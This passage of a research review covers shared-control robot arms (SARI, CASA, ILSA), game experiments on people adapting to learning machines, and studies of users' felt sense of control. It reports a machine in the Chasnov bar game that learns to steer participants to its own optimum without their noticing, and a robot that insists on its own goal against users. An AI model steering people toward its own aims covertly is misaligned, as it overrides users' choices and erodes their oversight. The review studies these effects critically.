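In the same example, pushing twice as hard reduces the miss from 40 cm to 33 cm, four times as hard to 25 cm, and ten times as hard to 14 cm. The arm never reaches the cup because this imaginary user eases off near it. A real user would probably hold the joystick at its limit. They would then reach the cup if their command were more than four times as strong as the robot's, since they have 20% of the blend against the robot's 80%, but the joystick may not allow that. With a ceiling of 0.6 on the robot's share, a command 1.5 times as strong is enough. Jonnavittula and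 colleagues used 0.6 in a later experiment so that participants could always steer the arm.

All this assumes that β stays at its ceiling, which is the failure the discriminator should prevent. In an idealised version of SARI, β equals the likelihood of the user's current command under their past behaviour toward the old goal. Let σ_D be the random variation in the past commands and σ_H the variation in the current ones. The average value of β is then

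E[β] = exp(−d² / 2(σ_D² + σ_H²)) / √(2π(σ_D² + σ_H²))

This is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so the ceiling still applies. Where E[β] is below the ceiling, the largest expected miss is E[β] · σ_D²/(σ_D² + σ_H²) · d. The table applies these formulas with a ceiling of 0.8 and a variation of 0.1 m for both past and current commands, a value that also appears in the simulations.

| Distance between old and new goal | Average β | Largest expected miss |
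|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.80 (at the ceiling) | 8 cm |
| 20 cm | 0.80 (at the ceiling) | 16 cm |
| 25 cm | 0.59 | 7 cm |
| 30 cm | 0.30 | 4 cm |
| 50 cm | 0.005 | 0.1 cm |

A cup 50 cm from the usual one should cause little trouble if the discriminator works, because the commands for reaching it look nothing like those for opening the fridge. The 40 cm miss occurs only if the software wrongly assigns high confidence to the old goal. A cup only 10 or 20 cm from the usual one is harder to handle, because the new commands fall within the normal variation of the old ones.

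In simulation, the measured error closely matched the formula for cases below the ceiling. The formula also implies that people who steered consistently in the past regain control more easily, since any departure from their habits stands out. This is a drawback for an assistive device, because an impairment that makes someone's commands erratic also makes it harder for the software to detect when they want something new.

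### What the user studies measured

SARI learned from the participants themselves in only the first of three user studies. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) first reported this study, and the longer paper by Jonnavittula and colleagues includes it again. Ten non-disabled people steered a robot arm with a joystick, beginning with two known goals, a notepad and a roll of tape. SARI reduced their effort about as much as a conventional method that was given the positions of both goals in advance.

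Participants then did two tasks that were new to the arm, reaching for a cup and opening a drawer, nine times each. The researchers retrained the software after every three attempts. They defined human effort as the time a person spent giving commands, divided by the average time the task took. At first people had to guide the whole movement. After six recorded attempts, the arm recognised the drawer task from the user's first commands, and effort was significantly lower than when people steered alone. One participant said, "by the end I didn't provide any assistance".

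The statistical test for the drawer task has 29 degrees of freedom, so it apparently treats 30 trials from ten people as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. The effect is still hard to doubt, because participants' practice alone could not make the arm open a drawer while nobody touched the joystick. In the last part of the study, participants returned to earlier tasks, and a model trained on everything they had done helped about as much as models trained on one task each.

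That may not hold as the number of tasks grows. In simulation, accuracy stayed constant for up to 20 goals but declined as the arm learned up to eight kitchen skills, such as stabbing fruit and pushing a bowl. Different skills pass through similar positions, so the software has trouble telling which one the user intends. Someone who used the arm for months might get more wrong help as it learned more skills. Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest training separate models for separate contexts, such as cooking and eating.

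They also show what happens when an arm cannot learn. The conventional method included the notepad and the tape as possible goals but not the drawer, which was next to the notepad. As a user steered toward the drawer, the software rated the notepad as an increasingly likely goal. The user and the robot kept pushing in opposite directions, and the arm got stuck. An assistant that never learns can take more control from its user than one that does, at least for tasks its designers left out.

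A second study, with ten other people, tested whether SARI returns control when it should. Participants dropped a lemon into a pan, poured from a soup can and stirred with a spatula, sometimes with models that had not been trained on the task. Jonnavittula and colleagues compared SARI with CASA, another method that learns new tasks. To save time, they trained all the models on expert demonstrations. On unfamiliar tasks, CASA's average β stayed close to the maximum of 0.6 and people took longer. SARI's β was significantly lower, and nine of the ten participants preferred it. The study is good evidence about returning control, but it compares fixed models and does not show how people change as an assistant learns from them.

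One disabled participant, who operates robot arms every day, also tested SARI in a pilot. The participant worked remotely for an hour, watching a video feed and using a wheelchair joystick to click buttons on a web page. The participant completed two tasks once with each of three methods, six runs in all. SARI reduced the time spent giving commands and rarely moved against the participant's commands. Experts had again supplied the training data, so none of SARI's intended users has yet taught it a task in these studies.

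Jonnavittula and colleagues count falling effort as success, which is reasonable when every joystick movement is tiring. But they did not measure whether people who had stopped steering still watched the arm, how quickly they would notice a wrong movement, or whether they could take over halfway through. They also did not test how well people could still steer without assistance after the last trial. The questionnaire asked about helpfulness, trust and preference, but not whether people felt in control. According to surveys the paper cites, disabled adults who operate assistive arms prefer sharing control to both full autonomy and steering alone. If so, some of them may not want their effort to fall close to zero.

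### Lifelong and incremental learning

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* presents CASA ("confidence-aware shared autonomy"), which addresses a flaw in methods that set β from the probability of the most likely goal. The probabilities of the known goals must add up to 1, so one goal can get a high probability even when the user's movement fits none of them. If there are two known goals and the movement has a likelihood of 0.001 under one and 0.0001 under the other, the software assigns the first goal 91%. In one test, the arm followed an ideal path to an unknown goal, and the probability of a wrong goal quickly rose to nearly 1.

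CASA instead computes how well each known goal explains the movement in absolute terms. In a notation that avoids the paper's own use of β, the confidence c in a goal is

c = n·m / 2(λ + extra cost)

Here n is the number of time steps so far, m is the number of dimensions of the command, and λ is a constant. The extra cost is how much worse the user's path is than the best path to that goal. The user's share of control is 1/c, capped at 1, so the user has a quarter of the control at a confidence of 4 and all of it at 1 or below. If confidence is low for every known goal, the robot asks for demonstrations and adds the new task to its list.

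Eleven people tested CASA with a keyboard and a simulated arm, giving five demonstrations of each new task. Before learning a task, CASA interfered significantly less than an older method that set its share of control by the distance to its predicted goal. After learning, CASA reduced users' effort compared with steering without assistance. The pouring task showed that performance measures can mislead, because the older method scored better on efficient movement by moving the arm smoothly to the wrong place, which prevented users from pouring.

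In CASA, learning is a separate step in which the robot hands over control and the user knowingly teaches it. SARI learns between ordinary uses, so its share of control can grow without the user deciding that it should. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2024) go further in *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* with ILSA, which updates after every use. They argue that SARI and CASA learn new tasks but then treat each one as unchanging, although a task can change in practice, for example when someone puts a shelf in the way.

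In ILSA, a network produces the robot's movement directly from the user's command and the state of the task, rather than blending commands by a weight. If the angle between the user's command and the network's movement is less than 60 degrees, the robot makes the network's movement. If the angle is larger, the robot pauses briefly, then follows the user's command if the user persists. This prevents the kind of deadlock in the drawer example. But the robot can also depart from the user's command by up to 60 degrees without pausing to alert the user.

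After each use, ILSA edits the recording before learning from it. If the robot went up into a shelf and the user pulled it back down, training on the raw recording would teach the robot the detour. ILSA replaces that stretch with a straight line from where the robot's mistaken movement began to where the user's correction ended. In a comparison of several versions, which one researcher ran five times each, the version that learned from raw recordings improved more slowly and less reliably. This supports Dragan and Srinivasa's warning that bad help corrupts the data an assistant learns from. However, ILSA treats every override as the correction of a mistake, so a user who changes their mind halfway would also teach the robot a new path.

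The study of ILSA has the best design for separating the machine's learning from the person's, which matters because people improve quickly with practice. *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), on a robotic hand that shares control with its user, reports a 23% fall in completion time over three trials and attributes it to users learning. In the ILSA study, Tao and colleagues gave ten people the learning assistant and ten others a fixed version, and each person did two tasks four times. With the learning version, average times fell from 92 to 48 seconds for pouring cereal and from 82 to 53 seconds for storing a pill bottle. By the fourth trial, the learning version was significantly faster than the fixed one on both tasks. The two groups did not differ significantly when steering without help, so a difference in skill is an unlikely explanation.

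The faster completion therefore came largely from the robot. But completion time does not measure how much people steered, how often they overrode the robot or how much attention they paid. Participants rated themselves as more in control with ILSA than when steering alone in the pill bottle task, but their ratings did not differ significantly in the cereal task. They gave these ratings only after the fourth trial, so there is no record of how their sense of control changed as the robot learned.

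| Method | When it learns | What happens in a disagreement | Test of learning with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASA | After deliberate demonstrations | The user gets full control if no known task fits | 5 demonstrations per new task, 11 people |
| SARI | Between uses | β falls if the input looks unfamiliar | 9 attempts per new task, 10 people |
| ILSA | After every use | The robot pauses, then follows a user who persists | 4 attempts per task, 10 people |

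### From single sessions to weeks

Recent papers describe the shift in control as a deliberate aim. *Stiffness Copilot* (2026) groups ILSA with methods that gradually increase autonomy while keeping the human involved. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) concludes from such work that designers must consider how to allocate control over time as well as at each instant. Designers could also leave that choice to the user, as with the assistance dial in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025).

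Newer robots increasingly use large generative models, and it is less clear when these should hand back control. Hagenow and colleagues describe representing uncertainty in these models as a key challenge. A model may produce several movements because it does not know what to do, or because there are several good ways to do the task, and only the first is a reason to ask for help. Some methods check for unusually high training error on the current situation, and others use the uncertainty of each small piece of the model's output. Hagenow and colleagues consider these methods promising but not yet reliable.

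No published study appears to have followed users for weeks while a robot arm learned their everyday tasks. The closest in length is *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), in which a man with quadriplegia used a mobile robot at home for twelve days to drink, open doors, wipe surfaces and photograph an aquarium. Sleeves on his forearms picked up faint muscle signals, and software translated them into commands. The researchers retrained this software about twice a day, mostly because the sleeves had shifted. They kept the system's configuration fixed for the last seven days. The robot could line itself up with an object, but only when he asked it to by voice. The system got better at reading his commands but did not learn to anticipate his tasks, so he never had to respond to a robot taking over more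 of the work.

*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) covers repeated teaching instead. Over three visits to a test home, people who care for older adults taught a pair of robot arms various tasks, and chose the tasks themselves on the last visit. The carers demonstrate a task and the robot then performs it, so the two do not share control of a movement. But the study compares how well people expect the robot to perform with how well it does, which the studies of SARI, CASA and ILSA did not measure. This comparison matters for shared control because users who have let go of the joystick need accurate expectations to know when to take it again.

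The most important changes with SARI may begin only after the experiments ended. By the ninth attempt, at least one participant had stopped steering. From then on, the software would learn from recordings with few or no human commands, and the user would get less practice with the joystick. If the user wanted a different cup a month later, the discriminator would have to detect the change, and the user would need enough skill to steer the arm there themselves.

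## Experiments in which person and machine adapt to each other

In the studies of SARI and ILSA, a robot arm and its user both changed with practice, but nobody could calculate beforehand how the two would end up behaving. Some researchers therefore use much simpler games, in which they assign one goal to the person and another to the machine. They can then work out the possible outcomes and check which one people reach. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three experiments with one such game. The experiments used the same goals and screen and differed only in how the machine adapted.

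### The game

Participants saw a bar on a web page and tried to keep it as small as possible by moving the mouse left or right. The mouse position is h, from −1 at the left edge of the window to +1 at the right. The height of the bar also depended on a second number, m, which the machine set and the screen did not show. The bar represented the person's cost:

c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

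The machine had a different cost to minimise:

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

Both costs depend on both numbers, so neither side alone determines its own. A person who could set both would choose h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, where the bar vanishes. The machine's cost is lowest at h = 0 and m = 0. The goals differ but are not directly opposed, so some changes lower one side's cost without raising the other's. The machine could read the mouse position but had no access to the person's cost function.

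### Four possible outcomes

Suppose that each side treats the other's number as fixed. Setting the derivative of c_H with respect to h to zero gives the person's best position, h = m/3 − 2/15. The same step for the machine gives m = h. In a Nash equilibrium both conditions hold, so neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own number. In symbols, where argmin over h means the value of h that gives the lowest cost:

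h_N = argmin over h of c_H(h, m_N), and m_N = argmin over m of c_M(h_N, m)

Substituting m = h into the person's condition gives h = h/3 − 2/15, so h and m are both −0.2.

The person can do better by taking the machine's reaction into account. If m always ends up equal to h, the person is really choosing both numbers at once. In a human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the person picks the best position given that the machine will respond with its own best action, R(h):

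h_S = argmin over h of c_H(h, R(h)), where R(h) = argmin over m of c_M(h, m) = h

With m = h, the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096. This is lowest at h = 0.2, so h and m are both 0.2.

Both sides can also anticipate each other. In a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, each side acts on an expectation of how the other will react, and both expectations are correct. Let the machine react along a line with slope L_M and the person along a line with slope L_H. The conditions are

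∂c_H/∂h + L_M · ∂c_H/∂m = 0 all along the person's line

∂c_M/∂m + L_H · ∂c_M/∂h = 0 all along the machine's line

The first condition includes both the direct effect of moving the mouse and the effect of the machine's reaction. The second is the equivalent condition for the machine. In this game, the stable solution has slopes of about 1.35 for the machine and −0.54 for the person.

The machine's optimum is h = 0 and m = 0, the pair that minimises c_M. Since the machine sets only m, it can reach this point only if the person moves the mouse to 0. Inserting each pair of positions into the two cost functions shows how well the person and the machine each do at that pair.

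| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### A faster machine left people better off

Each experiment had 20 participants, whom Chasnov and colleagues recruited online and paid $2 for 10 to 14 minutes. In the first, the machine changed its action by gradient descent, meaning that it repeatedly took a small step in the direction that lowered its own cost:

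new m = m − r(m − h)

Here r is the adaptation rate. The software updated m 60 times per second. With r = 0.003 it took about four seconds to close half the gap between m and h, and with r = 0.3 about a thirtieth of a second. The researchers tested seven rates, from 0, where m stayed at −0.2, to 1, where m always equalled h. Each participant played two 40-second trials at each rate, in random order. The software mirrored left and right in half of the trials so that people could not memorise a good position.

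At the slowest rate, people settled close to the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, they settled close to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, where their cost was lower and the machine's was the same.

To see why, suppose the game is at the Nash equilibrium and the person moves the mouse 0.1 to the right. If m stays where it is, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, so they move back. If m follows at once, the cost falls to 0.116, so they keep going. The person does not need to know that a machine is involved, because the bar already reflects the machine's reaction. Chasnov and colleagues simulated someone who tries small movements and follows those that shrink the bar, and the simulation reproduced the shift. Someone who judged each movement as if m were fixed would end up at the Nash equilibrium at every rate, not just at 0.

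This machine carried nothing over from one trial to the next, and at the highest rate it copied the mouse position. The experiment therefore compares fixed rules that react at different speeds. In the other two experiments, the machine learned from its participants over ten rounds of two 20-second trials each.

### A machine that learned how people react

In the second experiment the machine adjusted a policy, a rule that turns any mouse position into an action. The rule was a straight line, m = L_M · h plus a constant. In each round, the machine used the same slope twice but changed the constant the second time, and compared how far the two numbers had moved:

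estimated L_H = (h′ − h)/(m′ − m)

With the starting rule m = h, the theoretical value is −0.2. When m rises by 0.10, the person moves the mouse 0.02 to the left. The machine then adopted the slope that would be best if the person kept reacting this way:

new L_M = (1 − 2L_H)/(1 − L_H)

This gives 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17. The steeper line changes the person's best reaction, so each round produces a new estimate and an even steeper line, until the slope levels off at about 1.35.

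The final slopes on both sides did not differ significantly from the predicted ones. Mouse positions moved in the predicted direction but stopped significantly short of 0.28. At the predicted end point, the person's cost is a quarter lower than at the start, and the machine's is more than twice as high.

The machine did worse even though it responded optimally to an accurate estimate in every round. When it chose each new line, it treated the person's reaction as fixed, although the new line would change that reaction.

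### A machine that learned what pays

In the third experiment, the machine did not estimate the person's reaction at all. It played two trials per round with slightly different slopes, L and L + Δ, and compared its own median cost in each. It then shifted the slope in the direction that had lowered its cost:

new L = L − 2 · (c_M with slope L + Δ − c_M with slope L)/Δ

Chasnov and colleagues fixed the line so that it always passed through the machine's optimum, which left only the slope to learn. In theory, the first update lowers the slope from 1 to about 0.88, and later updates bring it toward 5/11 (about 0.45).

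At that slope the machine's optimum is also the person's best choice. If m = Lh, the person's cost contains two terms proportional to h: (2/15)h from the mouse and −(22/75)Lh from the machine's reaction. At L = 5/11 these cancel and the cost becomes about 0.096 + 0.40h², so the bar grows whichever way the person moves from the centre. They would still prefer both numbers to be 0.2, where their cost was 0.080, but if they move the mouse to 0.2, m rises only to about 0.09 and their cost is 0.112.

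Over the ten rounds, people's positions moved from around 0.2 to around 0, although their instructions, screen and effort to shrink the bar had not changed. Chasnov and colleagues describe the machine as effectively controlling people's actions even though people respond optimally to the cost they see. Anyone watching only the mouse would say that the person had chosen the position.

The sample may be smaller than the 20 participants the preprint reports. In its tests for this experiment, each t value is about three times the effect size, which fits about ten observations. In the second experiment the ratio is about 4.4, as it should be with 20. The shift away from the starting point is large enough to be convincing with either sample size. The claim that people arrived at the machine's optimum is weaker, because it depends on tests that found no significant difference, and tests on ten people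 could easily miss a modest one. The slope had not quite reached 5/11 by the last round.

In additional tests, the machine still reached its optimum when it started with a slope of 0, when the researchers moved the optimum to nine different places, and when they gave both sides cost functions of a different shape.

The person's cost at the machine's optimum is 20% higher than at the start of the experiment but a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium, where they would be with a machine that never reacts. The bar showed the square root of the cost, so it would have been only about 10% taller at the end than at the start, and participants might not have noticed. A questionnaire afterwards asked about effort, success and frustration, but not about whether participants felt in control.

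### Why speed alone does not decide who gains

A machine that adjusts only its action always ends up on its own best-response line, because once the person stops moving, the machine's action m drifts to the person's action h at any adaptation rate above 0. The rate determines where on this line the two settle, between −0.2 and 0.2. A machine that adjusts its policy changes the line, and so changes the result of every movement the person could make.

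The second and third machines had the same cost function and started from the same rule, but one raised its slope to 1.35 and the other lowered it toward 0.45. The results differed because the third machine measured its cost after people had adapted to each change. It repeatedly tried two versions and moved toward the better one, which required no theory of why people moved as they did.

The machine can still benefit from adapting at the right speed in this game, because its optimum, 0, happens to lie within the range from −0.2 to 0.2. At some moderate rate, the two should settle near that optimum without any policy learning. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in a similar game, where the machine's cost was close to zero at a middle rate and higher at slower and faster ones. A machine whose optimum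 lay outside that range could not reach it by changing speed.

### Repetitions and limits

Chasnov and colleagues published their study in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025. The closest thing to a replication, by Isa and colleagues, comes from the same laboratory and repeats only the experiment on speed. No independent group appears to have repeated the two experiments in which the machine learned a policy.

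Isa and colleagues extended the game so that the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one. Thirty people played each version, this time trying to keep a circle small. The outcome again shifted from the Nash equilibrium toward the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine became faster.

Another 30 people played with a grid of shaded dots around the cursor that showed the cost of nearby positions. This moved outcomes back toward the Nash equilibrium and raised people's cost at the middle rate. The dots showed what each position would cost if the machine's action stayed the same. That is nearly true with a slow machine, but with a fast one, a light spot can darken as soon as the person moves there. Extra information can therefore make people worse off if it leaves out the machine's reaction. In contrast, participants in the study by Belsare and colleagues benefited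 from seeing what the robot had inferred.

All these results come from an artificial task. The researchers assigned the costs, so participants had no wishes of their own and could not decide that a slightly taller bar was fine. Each side controlled only one or two numbers. People saw their exact cost at every moment, which nobody does when steering a robot arm or working with a software assistant. The researchers also chose conflicting goals on purpose, so that the possible outcomes would be far enough apart to distinguish. The experiments show that a learning machine can steer people who respond sensibly, but they cannot show how often real assistants have goals that would lead them to do so. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that the same methods could serve the user if designers based the machine's cost on, for example, the energy someone uses while walking in an exoskeleton.

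Ten minutes also gave people little chance to work out what the machine was doing and exploit it. In theory, they could respond to policy learning by reasoning about policies themselves, the machine could then go a level higher, and so on indefinitely. Chasnov and colleagues did not see this happen. But in *Rage against the machines*, an online economics experiment, many participants deliberately influenced a learning computer to their own advantage. They played against computers that followed one of five learning rules, without knowing which, and could exploit every rule except imitation.

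### A robot that estimates who will give way

Unlike the machines in the bar game, the bottle-clearing robot of Nikolaidis and colleagues explicitly estimated each person's adaptability p, the chance that they give way in a disagreement. It used this estimate to decide whether to insist.

In their model, people have a limited memory and react only to the robot's last few actions, in this experiment only the latest one. They may also be unsure where the robot is going, so

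P(switch) = p · P(the person thinks the robot is heading for the other bottle)

A movement straight ahead fits both bottles and therefore tells the person little.

The software allows p to be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Suppose it starts with all five values equally likely, and that the robot's goal and the person's response are both clear. Its average estimate of p is then 0.5. If the person insists on their own bottle once, the software multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − p and rescales the results, and the average falls to 0.25. If the person gives way instead, the average rises to 0.75.

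The robot uses this estimate and the rewards that the researchers set to decide whether to insist. It earns 11 points for reaching its preferred bottle and 10 for reaching the other, and loses 0.32 for each step of disagreement. The one-point gain therefore offsets about three steps of disagreement. Someone with p = 0.5 gives way after two steps on average, a loss of 0.64 points, so the robot should insist. Someone with p = 0.25 takes four steps on average, a loss of 1.28 points, so it should yield. This example is simplified, because the robot also discounts later rewards and accounts for uncertainty about the person's goal and adaptability.

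The experiment had 51 participants in three groups, and each participant cleared the table three times. One robot estimated the person's adaptability, one followed the person's preference, and one, the fixed robot, always went to its own bottle. The fixed robot performed best on the researchers' measure, followed by the one that estimated adaptability and then the one that followed the person's preference. Both differences were statistically significant. Of the 16 people who worked with the robot that estimated adaptability, 12 steered toward its bottle in at least one trial. This group rated its trust in the robot at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than the group with the fixed robot did.

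Both findings need qualification. The researchers measured performance in points that they assigned, and the better bottle was whichever one the participant had not picked, so people who switched gained nothing they could have recognised as a benefit. The researchers also warned participants that "the robot has a mind of its own", but only in the two groups whose robots adapted. People whose robot did not adapt apparently got no such warning, which could account for some of their distrust.

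Insisting does not always work for the person either. In simulations, some users with an adaptability of 0 still ended up at the robot's bottle. They had started by moving straight ahead, and by the time the software detected that they would not give way, the arm was so close to that bottle that it carried on.

### How much a person's refusal counts

In an earlier experiment by the same group, a person and a robot carried a table out of a room together. The table does not move if they push in opposite directions with equal force, so a robot that only tries to finish quickly must still take a stubborn partner into account. Kumar and colleagues list 69 participants for this 2016 study and 170 for the later journal paper. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), the later paper, reports that teams worked more effectively when both partners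 adapted than when only the robot did, and that people continued to trust the robot.

In the bottle experiment, the joystick only informs the software, so the person cannot block the robot's actions. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that a robot that maximised only task success would ignore the joystick and always go to its own bottle, so they added the 0.32 penalty for disagreement. How much the person's refusal counts therefore depends on the penalty the designer chooses. In the bar game, the machine's cost function has no comparable term, so its policy learning could reach the machine's own optimum.

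People can adapt to a robot without fully adopting or rejecting its plan. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes partial adaptation, in which people start with a wrong idea of what the robot can do and adjust their actions as they find out, without copying the robot's policy. A robot with this model can choose actions that reveal its abilities. That seems a better way to change someone's mind than persistence, because the person learns something they can use in their own decision.

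### Estimating the operator's reasoning during the task

Several newer controllers estimate why the operator acts as they do, and update the estimate as they work together. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* treats person and robot as players with separate cost functions and infers the person's cost function from their movements. Ten participants tracked a target, switching between active effort and passivity every minute as instructed. The controller's estimate of how much weight they gave to being on target rose and levelled off within about 15 seconds while they were active, then dropped quickly and stayed low when they went passive.

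The test shows that the method can distinguish effort from passivity, but it is less clear whether the method identifies what the person wants. The participants were passive because they were following instructions on the screen, not because they had stopped caring about the target. A stroke patient who very much wants to reach the target might get the same low estimate because of motor slacking.

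*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) uses a level-k model to estimate how far ahead the operator is reasoning about the robot. A level-0 operator acts as if the robot were not there, a level-1 robot responds optimally to that operator, a level-2 operator responds optimally to that robot, and so on. Such differences matter, as in the bar game, where someone who ignores the machine's reaction ends up at the Nash equilibrium and someone who takes it into account does better.

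The software calculates these policies before the task begins. During the task, it predicts what each candidate operator would make the system do next and compares the predictions with what happens. It adds up each candidate's errors, giving older ones less weight, and converts the totals into probabilities. The estimate can therefore change if the operator starts to reason differently halfway through.

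The robot then responds to the whole set of probabilities. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the operator will not push and a 40% chance that they will push with 10 newtons. A robot that considers only the most likely case prepares for no push. Under the simplifying assumptions that Ascencio Trejo and colleagues make, their robot prepares for the average, 4 newtons. In simulations of a standard stabilisation problem and of a robot arm moving in a plane, their method gave the robot a lower total cost than picking the most likely candidate or averaging the robot's stored responses. Its estimates also moved closer to the simulated operator's actual behaviour.

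No real person has used the system yet, and its simulated operators came from the kind of model that the software is built to recognise. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that the software cannot identify behaviour outside its set of candidates. It also assumes that operator and robot share a cost function, so they can differ in how they reason but not in their goals. If an operator changed their mind and steered away from the robot's target, the software would have to interpret this as some level of reasoning about the old target.

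## Whether operators feel the loss of control

The bar game left open whether people still feel in control when a machine steers them. Psychologists have studied this in people using autopilots, driving aids, computer mice and robot arms. In some experiments, people felt less in control as the machine did more. In others, they felt at least as much in control as before, although the machine had altered or ignored part of what they did.

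### How the feeling arises and how researchers measure it

According to the comparator model, long the dominant account of the sense of agency, the brain predicts the result of each movement as it sends the command to the muscles. If what the person then sees and feels matches the prediction, they feel that they caused the result, and a mismatch weakens that feeling. Someone who pushes a joystick to the left and sees the arm drift to the right should therefore feel less in control.

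*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) argues that this model explains control over one's own body better than control over outside events, such as the movement of a car. People can feel agency without having sent any command. In an experiment described in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), people stood still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them reached forward and moved. When they heard each movement announced in advance, they reported some control over the helper's hands. People also infer that they were in control when a task goes well. Cue integration theory holds that people weigh cues to control in proportion to their reliability. When a machine responds late or erratically, predictions are hard to check, so people rely more on the result.

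Researchers most often measure the feeling of control with a questionnaire. Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to give each a different rating, even if they feel equally in control in all of them. Luck also affects ratings. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (2018), Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe had participants steer a dot to a square that switched unpredictably between two colours. The square's colour when the dot arrived decided whether the attempt counted as a success. People reported more control after a success, although the steering was almost identical either way.

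Intentional binding is an indirect measure of the sense of agency. Participants watch a clock hand that turns once every 2.56 seconds, press a key when they like and hear a tone a quarter of a second later. They tend to report the key press as slightly later than it was and the tone as slightly earlier, so the interval seems shorter. Researchers treat this effect as a sign of agency because it disappears when the movement is involuntary. In a simpler version, participants just estimate the interval. The method needs many trials because single estimates are very noisy, and it requires a gap between action and effect that would be unnatural when driving. Binding agrees with ratings in some studies but not in others.

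People's time estimates and their own reports of control agreed in an early study of automation. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had people steer a simulated aircraft away from a collision. Participants chose a heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to carry it out, and the autopilot took over none, one, two or all of these steps. The more it took over, the longer the interval between the button press and the feedback seemed, and the less control people said they had. The interval between an action and its result usually seems shorter when the action is voluntary, an effect called binding. A review, *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, describes a similar experiment in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. Binding persisted with mild help but weakened significantly with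 medium and high help.

### A robot arm at five levels of help

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people control a robot arm with a joystick. The software had the correct target object and always generated a movement straight toward it. It blended the direction of this movement with the joystick's, and β was the robot's share of the blend. The joystick alone set the speed, and the arm stopped when the user let go. Even at β = 1, participants decided when the arm moved and how fast, but not where it went.

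In the first part of the study, each participant grasped a small can in five pairs of attempts without knowing the level of help (β). In the second attempt of each pair, β was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. In the first, it differed from that value by 0 to 0.4. Participants said which attempt involved more help, or whether the two were equal. They also rated the second attempt from 1 to 5 on four statements, such as whether they felt they were causing the movement they saw.

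Ratings on all four statements fell as β rose, mostly in the middle of the range. The differences between β levels were all significant except those between 0 and 0.25 and between 0.75 and 1.

When the two levels differed by 0.2 or more, more participants judged them correctly than incorrectly. At a difference of 0.1, most called them equal, so the threshold for noticing a difference seems to lie between 0.1 and 0.2. The threshold is not sharp, since participants got only three of the five comparisons right on average.

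Across the 120 rated grasps, people gave higher agency ratings to grasps with longer, less efficient paths (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues see this as a possible trade-off between felt control and performance. But more help both straightened the path and lowered the ratings, which could produce the correlation on its own. The correlation therefore does not show that clumsier movements make people feel more in control. Some grasps with high levels of help had both a nearly ideal path and an agency rating above the neutral 3.

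The procedure may have exaggerated the drop in agency. Participants had practised with the assistance beforehand, and the test asked them to judge both the amount of help and their own control. According to Wen and colleagues, people in this kind of situation tend to vary their ratings because they have noticed that the conditions vary.

### When users set the level themselves

In the second part, the same 24 people could use a dial to set β anywhere from 0 to 1, before or during a grasp. Each made eight recorded attempts, half with a thin water bottle and half with a golf ball on a tee, which needs more precise alignment. The researchers told them speed did not matter.

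The average level of assistance was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 attempts, around 1 in 20.3%, and exactly 0 in 4.7%. Few people, then, wanted to steer entirely alone, although their ratings in the first part were highest without help. But the dial started at 0.5 each time, which Collier and colleagues acknowledge may have drawn people to the middle.

In two thirds of the attempts, participants did not change the level while the arm was moving. Only 15.6% of attempts included a change large enough to notice, by the threshold from the first part. Using a dial while steering takes attention, which may have discouraged them from adjusting it, so the result does not show that they were content with one level throughout.

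Other research supports the idea that people value control for its own sake. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm either manually or fully automatically. The automatic mode took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher in the manual group. Collier and colleagues drew their own participants from the general public, and they caution that disabled users may experience agency differently.

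### The disagreement angle

A robot that is supposed to protect its user's sense of agency needs a way to estimate it without stopping to ask. Collier and colleagues propose the angle between the direction in which the user pushes and the direction in which the arm actually moves:

θ = arctan2(|a × a_human|, a · a_human)

As before, a_human is the user's command and a is the arm's. The cross product a × a_human grows with the sideways difference between the two commands, and the dot product a · a_human grows with their agreement. The function arctan2 converts these two products into the angle between the commands, from 0° (the arm goes where the user pushes) to 180° (the arm goes the opposite way).

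Suppose the user pushes straight ahead, the robot's direction is 60° to the right, and both commands are equally strong. The angle between the user's command and the combined command is then about 14° at β = 0.25, 30° at 0.5, 46° at 0.75 and 60° at 1. If the user is pushing straight at the object, the angle is 0° at every value of β, because the robot's direction is the same.

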